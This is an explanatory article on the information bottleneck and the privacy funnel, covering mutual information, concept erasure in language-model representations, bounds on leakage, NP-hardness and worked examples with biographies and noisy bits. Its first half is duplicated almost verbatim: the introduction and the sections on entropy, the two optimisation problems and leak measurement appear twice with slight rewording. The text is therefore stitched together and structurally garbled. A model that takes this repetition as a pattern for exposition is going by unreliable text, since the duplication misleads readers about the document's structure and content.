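# Information-theoretic tradeoffs between predicting the world and knowing little about one variable

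## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the privacy funnel

Information theory measures knowledge in bits, so it can quantify how much useful information a system must give up to know little about one particular variable. This tradeoff exists because variables in the world are correlated, and a system that predicts well usually learns things nobody intended it to learn. Two optimisation problems, the information bottleneck and the privacy funnel, describe the tradeoff exactly.

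A language model can turn a short professional biography into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use to recommend jobs or sort applications. The model's owner may want the representation to be useful for any task but reveal nothing about the person's gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use biographies of this kind, where the task is to predict the person's profession. Deleting "he" and "she" does not remove all the information about gender, because men and women enter professions in different proportions. A representation good enough to recover the profession therefore also allows a better-than-chance guess about gender. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe the ideal as a representation that keeps as much information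 as possible about the original while being statistically independent of gender. They add that perfect preservation and perfect erasure are incompatible when the rest of the content is entangled with gender.

X denotes the data (here the biography), S the sensitive variable (gender), Y the prediction target (profession), and Z the representation made from X.

### Entropy, log-loss and mutual information

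In a toy version, the biography is one word, "nurse" or "surgeon". Half the people are women, nine in ten nurses are women, and nine in ten surgeons are men.

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify it, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Gender therefore has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone reads the biography and 0.469 bits afterwards. The remaining entropy is written H(S|X).

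Mutual information, I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X), is the reduction in uncertainty about S from learning X. In the toy example, it is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, never negative, and zero exactly when they are independent.

Log-loss connects these quantities to prediction. If a forecaster assigns probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurs, the loss is −log₂ q(x) bits. A forecaster who gives each nurse a 90 percent chance of being a woman has a loss of 0.15 bits when that is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, which averages 0.469 bits if 90 percent of nurses are women. In general, if the true probabilities are p, a forecast q has an average loss of H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p) is the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The average loss is therefore lowest when the forecaster reports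 the true probabilities, and it then equals the entropy, as in the nurse example. Language models are also trained on log-loss, usually measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.443 bits), so differences in their loss are already in units of information.

The last concept needed is the Markov chain S → X → Z, which means that whoever makes Z uses X and perhaps some random noise, but has no separate access to S. The data-processing inequality then implies that I(S;Z) can't exceed either I(S;X) or I(X;Z), so processing X can't add information about S. For example, suppose Z is the occupation after randomly swapping "nurse" and "surgeon" in one record out of ten. The occupation then matches the gender stereotype in 82 percent of cases instead of 90, and its mutual information with S falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

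The same inequality also explains why no encoder, the rule p(z|x) that produces Z from X, can avoid the conflict. If anyone can recover the occupation exactly from Z, then Z carries at least as much information about gender as the occupation does, which is 0.531 bits.

### Two problems, one set of achievable pairs

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were after a definition of relevance. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so an engineer can compress a recording a great deal without losing any of the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable: the transcript if the goal is speech recognition, the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise voices. With S as that second variable and R as a limit on how much of the data Z may retain, the bottleneck problem is:

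maximise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, reversed the aim. S is now the private variable, and the user wants to disclose at least t bits about X while leaking as little as possible about S:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ t.

Both problems optimize over all encoders, and each encoder gives a point on a plane with coordinates I(X;Z) and I(S;Z). *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) describes the set of all such points for a given joint distribution of S and X. Solutions to the bottleneck form the upper boundary of this set, and solutions to the funnel form the lower boundary. The boundaries meet at the origin, where Z is constant, and at (H(X), I(S;X)), where Z reveals X completely. Between these points, two encoders can disclose the same amount about X but different amounts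 about S.

The one-word biographies show such a gap. Swapping the occupation in a tenth of the records leaves I(X;Z) at 0.531 bits and leaks 0.320 bits about gender. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) reports that random swapping is the optimal bottleneck encoder for a symmetric pair of bits like this one, so it is the worst choice for privacy at that level of disclosure. Blanking out the occupation in 46.9 percent of the records instead also gives an I(X;Z) of 0.531 bits but leaks only 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits, so it is better for privacy at the same level of disclosure.

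Makhdoumi and colleagues looked for the same gap in a sample from the 1994 United States census. The private variable S combined a person's age group with whether their income exceeded $50,000. The data for release were age group, gender and education, which formed 56 combinations. Their algorithm starts by releasing everything, then merges two released values at a time, choosing the merge that removes the most information about S while keeping I(X;Z) above t. A second version approximates the upper boundary instead. The area between the two curves shows how much more a careless design could leak at the same level of disclosure. This area understates the true range because a greedy search can stop short of the optimum on either side.

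The set of achievable pairs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points is also achievable. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) shows this by taking two encoders, using one with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, and letting Z record which one was used. The choice of encoder is independent of X and S, so each information quantity is the weighted average of its values under the two encoders. The upper boundary of the set is therefore concave and the lower one convex.

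The funnel is not a convex optimisation problem, the kind for which standard software reliably finds the global optimum, because the set of permitted encoders need not be convex even though the set of achievable pairs is. For a fixed distribution of the data, I(X;Z) and I(S;Z) are both convex functions of the table p(z|x). Convex optimisation allows minimising I(S;Z), but not a constraint that I(X;Z) be large. For example, an encoder that always reports the occupation truthfully and one that always reports the opposite each disclose the full bit about X. If their two tables are averaged, without recording which encoder was used, Z becomes a coin flip that discloses nothing, so the average of two permitted encoders can be forbidden. The bottleneck is also non-convex, because it maximises a convex function.

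Bruno and Vaccaro show that computing the optimum is NP-hard for both the bottleneck and the funnel, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. For the funnel, even approximating the optimum to within 1/(4n²) bits is NP-hard, where n is the number of values X can take. At n = 56, as in the census example, that margin is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. It is still unknown whether a coarser approximation, good enough for any practical purpose, is also hard to compute in the worst case.

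### Why mutual information measures the leak

The usual justification for measuring the harm of a leak by I(S;Z) comes from *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). The paper assumes an adversary who knows the joint distribution of S and X, knows the encoder, and has unlimited computing power. The adversary makes a probability forecast of S before and after seeing Z, each time choosing the forecast with the lowest expected loss. The leak is the average reduction in that loss.

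Under log-loss, the adversary's best forecast of S has an expected loss of H(S) before seeing Z and H(S|Z) afterwards, so the adversary's gain is exactly I(S;Z). In the toy example with swapped occupations, the expected loss for forecasting gender falls from 1 bit to 0.680 bits.

A real adversary may care about something else, such as the number of correct guesses. Makhdoumi and colleagues cover this case with a theorem. Let the cost be any function whose absolute value never exceeds L. Then

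gain ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), with I(S;Z) in nats.

The proof starts with a particular value z. The old forecast was the best under the old probabilities, so any advantage of the new forecast comes from the change in the probabilities of S. That advantage is at most 2L times the total change, Σ|p(s|z) − p(s)|. By Pinsker's inequality, the total change is at most √(2D), where D is the divergence between the new and old probabilities. Averaging over z then gives the bound, because the average of D is I(S;Z) and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

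The square root makes this a weak guarantee for small leaks. Let S be a fair bit, and let the adversary pay 1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one, so that L = 1. A leak of 0.001 bits is 0.000693 nats, and the bound comes to 0.074. An adversary who used to be right half the time could therefore, as far as the theorem goes, now be right 57.4 percent of the time. The true figure depends on the form of the leak:

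| How Z leaks 0.001 bits about a fair bit S | Correct guesses | Theorem's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A faint noisy copy of S for everybody | 51.9% | 57.4% |
| S in full for one person in 1,000, a blank for the rest | 50.05% | 57.4% |

The bound is four times too high for the faint copy and about 150 times too high for the rare full disclosure. For the faint copy, the gain in accuracy does shrink only with the square root of the leak, so the square root in the bound is not an artefact of the proof. Cutting the leak to a quarter therefore only halves the adversary's advantage. The bound reaches 50 percentage points at a leak of 0.045 bits. No observation can improve a coin-flip guess by more than that, so the bound is uninformative for larger leaks.

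The second row of the table shows a different problem: the average measure rates both leaks as equally mild, even though one of them exposes somebody completely. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz therefore also define a worst-case measure, the gain from the most informative value of Z, which is about 0.001 bits for the faint copy and a full bit for the rare disclosure. A follow-up, *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014), points out that under log-loss the average gain is zero exactly when the worst-case gain is zero.

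## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the privacy funnel

Information theory measures information in bits, so it can quantify how much useful information a system must give up to hold little information about one particular variable. This tradeoff exists because variables in the world are correlated, so a system that predicts well usually picks up information nobody meant it to have. Two optimisation problems, the information bottleneck and the privacy funnel, describe the tradeoff exactly.

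Suppose a language model turns a short professional biography into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use to recommend jobs or sort applications. Its owner wants the representation to serve any task yet reveal nothing about the person's gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses biographies of this kind, with the task of predicting the person's profession. Deleting "he" and "she" is not enough, because men and women enter professions in different proportions, so a representation good enough to recover the profession also supports a better-than-chance guess about gender. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) define the ideal as a representation that keeps as much information as possible about the original while being statistically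 independent of the sensitive attribute. They add that perfect preservation and perfect erasure cannot both be achieved when the rest of the content is entangled with that attribute.

X is the data (here the biography), S is the sensitive variable (gender), Y is the target to predict (profession), and Z is the representation made from X.

### Entropy, log-loss and mutual information

In a toy version, the biography is one word, "nurse" or "surgeon". Half the people are women, nine in ten nurses are women, and nine in ten surgeons are men.

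The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify it, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Gender therefore has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone reads the biography, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty, written H(S|X), remain afterwards.

Mutual information, I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about S on average. It is symmetric in its two variables, never negative, and zero exactly when they are independent. In the toy example, it is 0.531 bits.

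Log-loss connects these quantities to prediction. If a forecaster gives probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurs, the log-loss is −log₂ q(x). A forecaster who gives a nurse a 90 percent chance of being a woman has a loss of 0.15 bits if the nurse is a woman and 3.32 bits if not. If 90 percent of nurses are women, the average loss is 0.469 bits, which equals the entropy. In general, if the true probabilities are p, a forecast q has an average loss of H(p) + D(p‖q), where H(p) is the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The average loss is therefore lowest, at H(p), when the forecaster announces the true probabilities. Language models are also trained on log-loss, usually with natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is 1.443 bits), so differences in their loss are in units of information.

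The Markov chain S → X → Z means that Z is made from X, and perhaps some random noise, without separate access to S. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that I(S;Z) exceeds neither I(S;X) nor I(X;Z). Processing X can therefore lose information about S but never add any. Suppose Z is the occupation after a random swap of "nurse" and "surgeon" in one record out of ten. A guess of gender from Z is right in 82 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent from X, and I(S;Z) is 0.320 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for I(S;X).

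The same inequality shows that the conflict is unavoidable for every encoder, the rule p(z|x) that produces Z from X. If anyone can recover the occupation exactly from Z, then Z carries at least the 0.531 bits about gender that the occupation carries.

### Two problems, one set of achievable pairs

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were after a definition of relevance. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so an engineer can compress a recording a great deal without losing any of the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable: the transcript if the goal is speech recognition, the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise voices. With S as that second variable and R as a limit on how much of the data Z may retain, the bottleneck problem is:

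maximise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, reversed the aim. S is now the private variable, and the user wants to disclose at least t bits about X while leaking as little as possible about S:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ t.

Both problems optimize over all encoders. Each encoder gives one point on a plane, with coordinates I(X;Z) and I(S;Z). *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) describes the set of all such points for a given joint distribution of S and X. The bottleneck traces the upper boundary of this set and the funnel traces the lower boundary. The two curves start at the origin, where Z is constant, and meet again at (H(X), I(S;X)), where Z reveals X completely. Between these endpoints, two encoders can disclose the same amount about X but different amounts about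 S.

In the one-word biographies, swapping the occupation in a tenth of the records leaves I(X;Z) at 0.531 bits and leaks 0.320 bits about gender. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) reports that random swapping is the optimal encoder for the bottleneck when the variables are a symmetric pair of bits, as they are here. Random swapping is therefore the worst choice for privacy at that level of disclosure. Blanking out the occupation in 46.9 percent of the records and leaving the others intact also gives an I(X;Z) of 0.531 bits, but leaks only 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits.

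Makhdoumi and colleagues looked for the same gap in a sample of real records from the 1994 United States census. The private variable S was a person's age group and whether their income exceeded 50,000 dollars. The data X for release were age group, gender and education, which gave 56 combinations. Their algorithm starts by releasing everything, then merges two released values at a time, choosing the merge that removes the most information about S while keeping I(X;Z) at or above t. A second version approximates the upper boundary instead. The area between the two curves shows how much more about S a careless design could leak at the same level of disclosure. This area understates the true range, because a greedy search can stop short of the optimum for either curve.

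The set of achievable pairs is always convex. To show this, Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, take two encoders, use one with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, and let Z record which was used. Because this choice is independent of X and S, both information quantities are weighted averages of the two encoders' values, so every point on the line segment between two achievable pairs is also achievable. The upper boundary of the set is therefore concave and the lower one convex.

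Although the achievable pairs of I(X;Z) and I(S;Z) form a convex set, the permitted encoders do not, so the funnel is not a convex optimisation problem, the kind for which standard software reliably finds the global optimum. For a fixed distribution of the data, I(X;Z) and I(S;Z) are both convex functions of the table p(z|x). Minimising I(S;Z) therefore fits convex optimisation, but requiring I(X;Z) to be large does not. For example, an encoder that reports the occupation truthfully and another that always reports the opposite each disclose the full bit about X. Averaging their two tables, without recording which encoder was used, makes Z a coin flip that discloses nothing, so the average of two permitted encoders can be forbidden. The bottleneck has a similar difficulty because it maximises a convex function.

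Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing either optimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP. For the funnel, even approximating the optimum to within 1/(4n²) bits is NP-hard, where n is the number of values X can take. At n = 56, as in the census example, that margin is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. It is still unknown whether a coarser approximation, good enough in practice, is also hard to compute in the worst case.

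### Why mutual information measures the leak

The usual justification for measuring the harm of a leak by I(S;Z), rather than some other quantity, comes from *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). The paper considers an adversary who knows the joint distribution of S and X, knows the encoder, and has unlimited computing power. The adversary makes a probability forecast of S before seeing Z and revises it afterwards, each time choosing the forecast with the lowest expected loss. The leak is the average fall in that loss.

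Under log-loss, the adversary's lowest expected loss in forecasting S is H(S) before seeing Z and H(S|Z) afterwards, so the adversary gains exactly I(S;Z). In the toy example with swapped occupations, the lowest expected loss in forecasting gender falls from 1 bit to 0.680 bits.

A real adversary may care about something else, such as the number of correct guesses. Makhdoumi and colleagues cover this case with a theorem. Let the cost be any function whose absolute value never exceeds L. Then

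gain ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), with I(S;Z) in nats.

The proof first bounds the new forecast's advantage for a single value z. The old forecast was the best one under the old probabilities, so any advantage of the new forecast comes from the change in the probabilities of S. That advantage is at most 2L times the total change, Σ|p(s|z) − p(s)|. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total change by √(2D), where D is the divergence between the new and old probabilities. Averaging over z completes the proof, because the average of D is I(S;Z) and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

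The square root makes this a weak guarantee for small leaks. Let S be a fair bit, and let the adversary pay 1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one, so that L = 1. A leak of 0.001 bits is 0.000693 nats, and the bound comes to 0.074. As far as the theorem goes, an adversary who used to be right half the time could now be right 57.4 percent of the time. The true figure depends on the form of the leak:

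| How Z leaks 0.001 bits about a fair bit S | Correct guesses | Theorem's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A faint noisy copy of S for everybody | 51.9% | 57.4% |
| S in full for one person in 1,000, a blank for the rest | 50.05% | 57.4% |

The bound is four times too high for the faint copy and about 150 times too high for the rare full disclosure. With the faint copy, the gain in accuracy shrinks only with the square root of the leak, so cutting the leak to a quarter only halves the adversary's advantage. The square root in the bound is therefore not an artefact of the proof. At a leak of 0.045 bits, the bound reaches 50 percentage points, which is the most that any observation could add to a coin-flip guess, so it gives no useful limit for larger leaks.

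The rare full disclosure leaks as little on average as the faint copy, but it exposes somebody completely. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz therefore also define a worst-case measure, the adversary's gain from the single most informative value of Z, which is about 0.001 bits for the faint copy and a full bit for the rare disclosure. At zero leakage, the average and worst-case conditions are equivalent under log-loss, as *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) points out, and no adversary can do better than an uninformed guess.

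Asoodeh and Calmon have reservations about using mutual information. Its meaning is best established for long runs of independent samples, whereas a leak may involve a single release about one person. It is also hard to estimate from samples. A designer who cares about correct guesses or squared error can measure those directly, and Asoodeh and Calmon build versions of the funnel that do. In support of mutual information, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz cite a result that, for variables with three or more values, log-loss is the only smooth loss function that rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to what happened. Differential privacy, the best-known rival standard, limits how much one person's record can change a published output. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that it gives no general guarantee about I(S;Z), and note that it does not account for correlations in the data.

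### The capability tax

The capability tax is the loss of performance on things one wanted to keep that results from excluding S or a whole domain of knowledge. It can be measured by log-loss. The best forecast of Y has expected log-loss H(Y|X) given the full data X and H(Y|Z) given only the representation Z, so the tax is H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z). If Z must serve every task instead of just predicting Y, the corresponding loss is H(X) − I(X;Z).

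Part of this tax is unavoidable, and better engineering could remove the rest. Suppose forecasts of Y have an expected log loss of 2.0 bits from the full data, 2.3 bits from the best possible representation that leaks nothing about S, and 2.5 bits from the representation a trained network actually produces. The tax is 0.5 bits, of which 0.3 is unavoidable if nothing about S may leak, and 0.2 is due to the network's shortcomings. Researchers seldom know the middle figure, so they use a lower bound instead. The split is correct if the bound is tight, meaning that some system reaches it, but a loose bound makes some of the unavoidable loss look like bad engineering.

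*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics of an image representation before erasure to predict how much one linear erasure method will damage a wanted task. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the predictions track the observed losses. This comes close to measuring the smallest loss that any method could achieve, but the predictions apply to only one method.

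### Representations, predictions and weights

The accuracy lost by requiring ignorance of S depends on where the requirement applies. A released representation Z is the most exposed case because the recipient can run any analysis on it. In work by He and colleagues, hospitals share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive variable S is the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment that is strongly associated with the diagnosis Y. He and colleagues distinguish imputation, which is what the diagnosis alone reveals about the tube, from conditional leakage, which is what Z adds among patients with the same diagnosis. When the X-ray X determines Y and Y is correlated with S, requiring I(S;Z) = 0 always reduces accuracy on Y, but requiring only that Z add nothing about S beyond Y need not, since the hospital could release the diagnosis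 itself.

Protecting a prediction of one target is a narrower problem. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, maximise I(Y;Z) subject to I(S;Z) = 0 and a limit on I(X;Z). Information about S that doesn't help predict Y can be removed without making the prediction worse. Above a critical rate, the limit on I(X;Z) has no effect, and the only remaining constraint is the conflict between predicting Y and hiding S. A yes-or-no output also holds at most one bit, so it cannot leak more than that about anything.

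For a trained model with weights W, the chain becomes S → X → W, where X is the whole training corpus and S is what there is to know about a domain such as virology. If a developer deletes virology texts and trains on the filtered corpus X′, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;W) ≤ I(S;X′). Filtering therefore guarantees that W has little information about virology only to the extent that the remaining text is uninformative about it, and a cell biology textbook, for example, still contains some of that information.

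The probabilities also mean something different for weights than for representations. Gender varies across biographies, so researchers can estimate its distribution by counting. But the facts of virology are fixed, so I(S;W) has a straightforward value only in artificial corpora whose facts an experimenter draws at random. For real domains, researchers use substitutes such as the model's log-loss on virology text. A model that learned no virology in training can also still use information in its input, and may make sense of a virology paper that a user pastes into the prompt.

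## A four-valued source and a noisy bit: the funnel computed by hand

The privacy funnel is hard to compute in general, but two simple bounds hold for every joint distribution of S and X. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, prove that if a representation keeps t bits about X, then

max{0, t − H(X|S)} ≤ smallest possible leak ≤ t · I(S;X)/H(X).

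The bounds can be far apart, and the funnel can equal either one. It follows the lower bound for a certain four-valued source, so erasing S loses as little useful information as possible. For a noisy bit, the funnel follows the upper bound, and erasing S completely means losing all the useful information.

### Where the bounds come from

The lower bound follows from the Markov chain S → X → Z. The encoder's only input is X, so I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S). The last term is the information Z adds about X when S is already known, which is at most H(X|S). So if Z keeps t bits about X, it leaks at least t − H(X|S) bits about S.

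The upper bound comes from a simple encoder that publishes X in full for a random fraction t/H(X) of the records and a blank for the rest. It keeps an average of t bits per record and leaks the same fraction of I(S;X), so the best encoder leaks no more than this.

Perfect erasure means a leak of zero, so by the lower bound t can be at most H(X|S). Since H(X|S) = H(X) − I(S;X), perfect erasure loses at least I(S;X) bits of utility. Nothing so far guarantees that any encoder can keep all H(X|S) bits without leaking.

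### Example (a): four values and their parity

Let X be uniform on {1, 2, 3, 4}, and let S record whether X ≤ 2. Then H(X) is 2 bits, and both I(S;X) and H(X|S) are 1 bit. The bounds put the smallest leak between max{0, t − 1} and t/2.

Let Z be the parity of X, odd or even. Parity keeps 1 bit of information about X because it halves the number of possible values. It leaks nothing because {1, 2} and {3, 4} each contain one odd and one even number. Perfect erasure therefore loses exactly 1 bit of information about X, the minimum the bound allows.

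Other encoders that keep 1 bit leak much more. Publishing X for a random half of the records leaks half a bit, and publishing S leaks a full bit.

Encoders that publish parity also give the rest of the curve. To keep less than 1 bit, an encoder can blank out the parity in some records. To keep 1 + λ bits, it can publish the parity in every record and the exact value of X in a fraction λ of them, which leaks λ bits. So the funnel equals the lower bound at every t.

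### Example (b): a bit with noise

Now let X be a fair bit, and let S be X flipped with probability 0.1. As in the one-word biography, X is occupation and S is gender. H(X) is 1 bit, I(S;X) is 0.531 bits and H(X|S) is 0.469 bits. The lower bound would allow a representation to keep 0.469 bits about occupation without leaking anything about gender.

No encoder that sees only the occupation can keep any of them. Suppose it outputs z with probability a for a nurse and b for a surgeon. A woman's record then produces z with probability 0.9a + 0.1b, and a man's with probability 0.1a + 0.9b. The difference is 0.8(a − b), which is zero only if a = b. If Z reveals nothing about whether the record is a woman's or a man's, then a = b for every z, so Z is independent of occupation too.

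To find the least leak at other levels, let q be the probability that X = 1 after a reader sees a particular z. That z supplies 1 − h(q) bits about X, where h(q) is the entropy of a bit with probability q, and 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8q) bits about S. Writing u = 1 − 2q gives the series

1 − h(q) = (1/ln 2) · (u²/2 + u⁴/12 + u⁶/30 + …).

The noise multiplies u by 0.8, so it multiplies the successive terms by 0.64, 0.64², 0.64³ and so on. The ratio of information about S to information about X is a weighted average of these factors. The ratio is close to 0.64 when z reveals little about X, and falls as u grows and the later terms gain weight. It reaches its minimum, 0.531, when z reveals X completely.

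Every bit kept therefore leaks at least 0.531 bits, and random blanking leaks exactly that, so the funnel equals the upper bound. An encoder that keeps 0.469 bits must leak at least 0.249 bits, although the lower bound there is zero. Perfect erasure loses the whole bit of utility, although the lower bound requires a loss of only 0.531 bits.

### When zero leakage is possible

Parity works in example (a) because it varies with X but has the same average for both values of S. Calmon and colleagues prove that, for finite alphabets, perfect erasure can keep some utility exactly when there is a function f(X), not always zero, whose average is zero for every value of S. Subtracting parity's average from it gives such a function.

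Given such an f, an encoder can toss a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + εf(x), with ε small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. Because f averages to zero for each value of S, heads has probability ½ whatever S is, so the coin is independent of S. In example (a), setting f = 1 for even numbers, f = −1 for odd ones and ε = ½ makes the coin reproduce parity.

The alphabet sizes often determine whether f exists. Finding f means choosing one number for each value of X to satisfy one linear equation for each value of S. A solution always exists if X has more values than S, but if X is a single bit, one exists only when X and S are independent. Example (b) therefore has no such f at any level of noise short of complete randomness.

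The principal inertia components measure how strongly functions of X correlate with functions of S, and so how close a distribution comes to allowing perfect erasure. The largest component is the highest squared correlation between any such pair of functions. Each later component is the highest that remains among functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When X has no more values than S, the smallest component is the share of variance that S explains in the function of X it explains least. When X has more values, Calmon and colleagues set this quantity to zero. Some utility is possible with zero leakage if and only if this quantity is zero. Example (b) has a single component, 0.8² = 0.64.

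The smallest component is also an upper bound on the best achievable ratio of leak to utility. In example (b), this ratio is 0.531, so the bound of 0.64 is correct but not tight.

Two published statements of these conditions contain errors. Calmon and colleagues state in a footnote that perfect erasure is impossible when S is binary and depends on X. Example (a) contradicts this, though the rule does hold when X is binary. Asoodeh and Calmon state that the distributions p(s|x) must be linearly independent, but they must be linearly dependent.

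The largest component between S and the released Z, written λ, limits how often an adversary can guess S correctly. For a fair bit S, Calmon and colleagues' bound implies that the share of correct guesses is at most ½ + ½√λ. For the faint noisy copy that leaks 0.001 bits, this limit is 51.9 percent, which equals the adversary's best possible rate, whereas the bound based on mutual information gave 57.4 percent. For the rare full disclosure, the limit is 51.6 percent, still well above the true best rate of 50.05 percent.

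### Pooling many records

Encoding several records together can reduce the leak. Calmon and colleagues show that if the smallest component for one record is δ, the smallest component for n independent records from the same distribution is δⁿ. For ten of the one-word biographies, this is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012.

Suppose an encoder publishes only whether the number of nurses among the ten people is even. This keeps 1 bit about the occupations and leaks 0.008 bits about the ten genders. Encoding each record separately to disclose a total of 1 bit leaks at least 0.531 bits, or 64 times as much. The improvement applies when only 1 bit out of 10 is disclosed, and few users would want that particular bit.

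Pooling gives no such advantage in the information bottleneck. Asoodeh and Calmon recount that the bottleneck's optimum for n independent records is n times the optimum for one.

### When a representation reaches the ceiling

Even when perfect erasure is possible, it can lose more than I(S;X) bits about X. If we add a third, equally common occupation to the toy example, pharmacist, with equal numbers of women and men, then X has three values and S has two, so some private disclosure must exist. The best one reveals whether the person is a pharmacist, which keeps 0.918 bits and leaks nothing. The upper bound H(X|S) is 1.231 bits, so a quarter of what it allows cannot be achieved. The coin construction keeps only 0.459 bits.

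The functional representation lemma helps explain the shortfall. For any S and X, the lemma guarantees a variable Z that is independent of S and, together with S, determines X exactly. Such a Z contains everything about X that S lacks, but building it may require access to S. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, start from the identity

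I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − I(S;Z|X).

The subtracted term is zero exactly when an encoder can make Z from X without using S. The ceiling is therefore attainable if and only if such a functional representation exists, which Coban and colleagues call perfect.

Access to S doesn't always close the gap. In example (b), it raises the amount kept from zero to 0.2 bits, still short of 0.469. The gap matters less for large records. Coban and colleagues cite a guarantee that, with access to S, some Z keeps at least H(X|S) − log₂(I(S;X) + 1) − 4 bits. If H(X|S) is 1,000 bits and I(S;X) is 15 bits, that Z keeps at least 992 bits.

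For encoders that see only X, Coban and colleagues determine exactly when the ceiling is attainable. This depends on the probabilities p(x|s), not on how common each value of S is. A necessary condition is that each x has the same probability under every s for which it is possible. In example (a), X = 1 has probability ½ when X ≤ 2 and is impossible otherwise, so the condition holds. In example (b), "nurse" has probability 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, so the condition fails.

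This condition is also sufficient when S or X has only two values. For a yes-or-no attribute, the ceiling is therefore attainable only if every value of X either reveals S completely or gives no evidence about it. In most real data, some values give partial evidence, as occupation does about gender, so perfect erasure must lose more information than I(S;X).

With more values, the condition is no longer sufficient. Suppose S is uniform on {1, 2, 3} and each value of X rules out one value of S and leaves the other two equally likely. A perfect representation would have to divide the three values of S into non-overlapping groups, each matching the set that some x allows. Those sets are all pairs, and three values can't be divided into non-overlapping pairs. The smallest component in this example is 0.25, so no private disclosure is possible at all.

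| Distribution | Ceiling H(X\|S), bits | Most kept with zero leakage, bits | Smallest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Four values, S = whether X ≤ 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Fair bit, 10% noise | 0.469 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Nurse, surgeon or pharmacist | 1.231 | 0.918 | 0 |
| Each x rules out one of three values of S | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Coban and colleagues generalise the grouping argument into a linear program. A perfect representation exists exactly when some weighted mixture of valid groupings reproduces the table p(x|s). Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of values of S but polynomially with the number of values of X. Deciding whether the ceiling is attainable is NP-complete in general, even when each s allows exactly three equally likely values of X. Deciding whether any private disclosure exists is much easier, because it requires only computing the rank of a matrix.

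### Closed forms for binary variables

Asoodeh and Calmon derive formulas for both boundaries when X and S are bits. Let X equal 1 with probability p ≤ ½, let S be X flipped with probability δ, and write p∗δ for p(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p), the probability that S = 1. The upper boundary, which the bottleneck attains, is a 1970s result by Wyner and Ziv known as Mrs. Gerber's Lemma:

largest leak = h(p∗δ) − h(δ∗h⁻¹(h(p) − t)),

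where h⁻¹ returns the probability between 0 and ½ that has the given entropy. At p = ½, δ = 0.1 and t = 0.531, this gives 0.320 bits, the leak from randomly swapping a tenth of the occupations.

Asoodeh and Calmon call the corresponding result for the funnel Mr. Gerber's Lemma. One way to write the lower boundary is to let α run from 0 to 1 and set q = min(p/α, ½). Then

t = h(p) − αh(q),

smallest leak = h(p∗δ) − αh(q∗δ) − (1 − α)h(δ).

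The formulas describe an encoder that reveals X in a fraction 1 − α of the records. It gives the rest a common label, under which X = 1 with probability q. For a fair bit, q is always ½, so the label is a blank and the formulas reduce to example (b).

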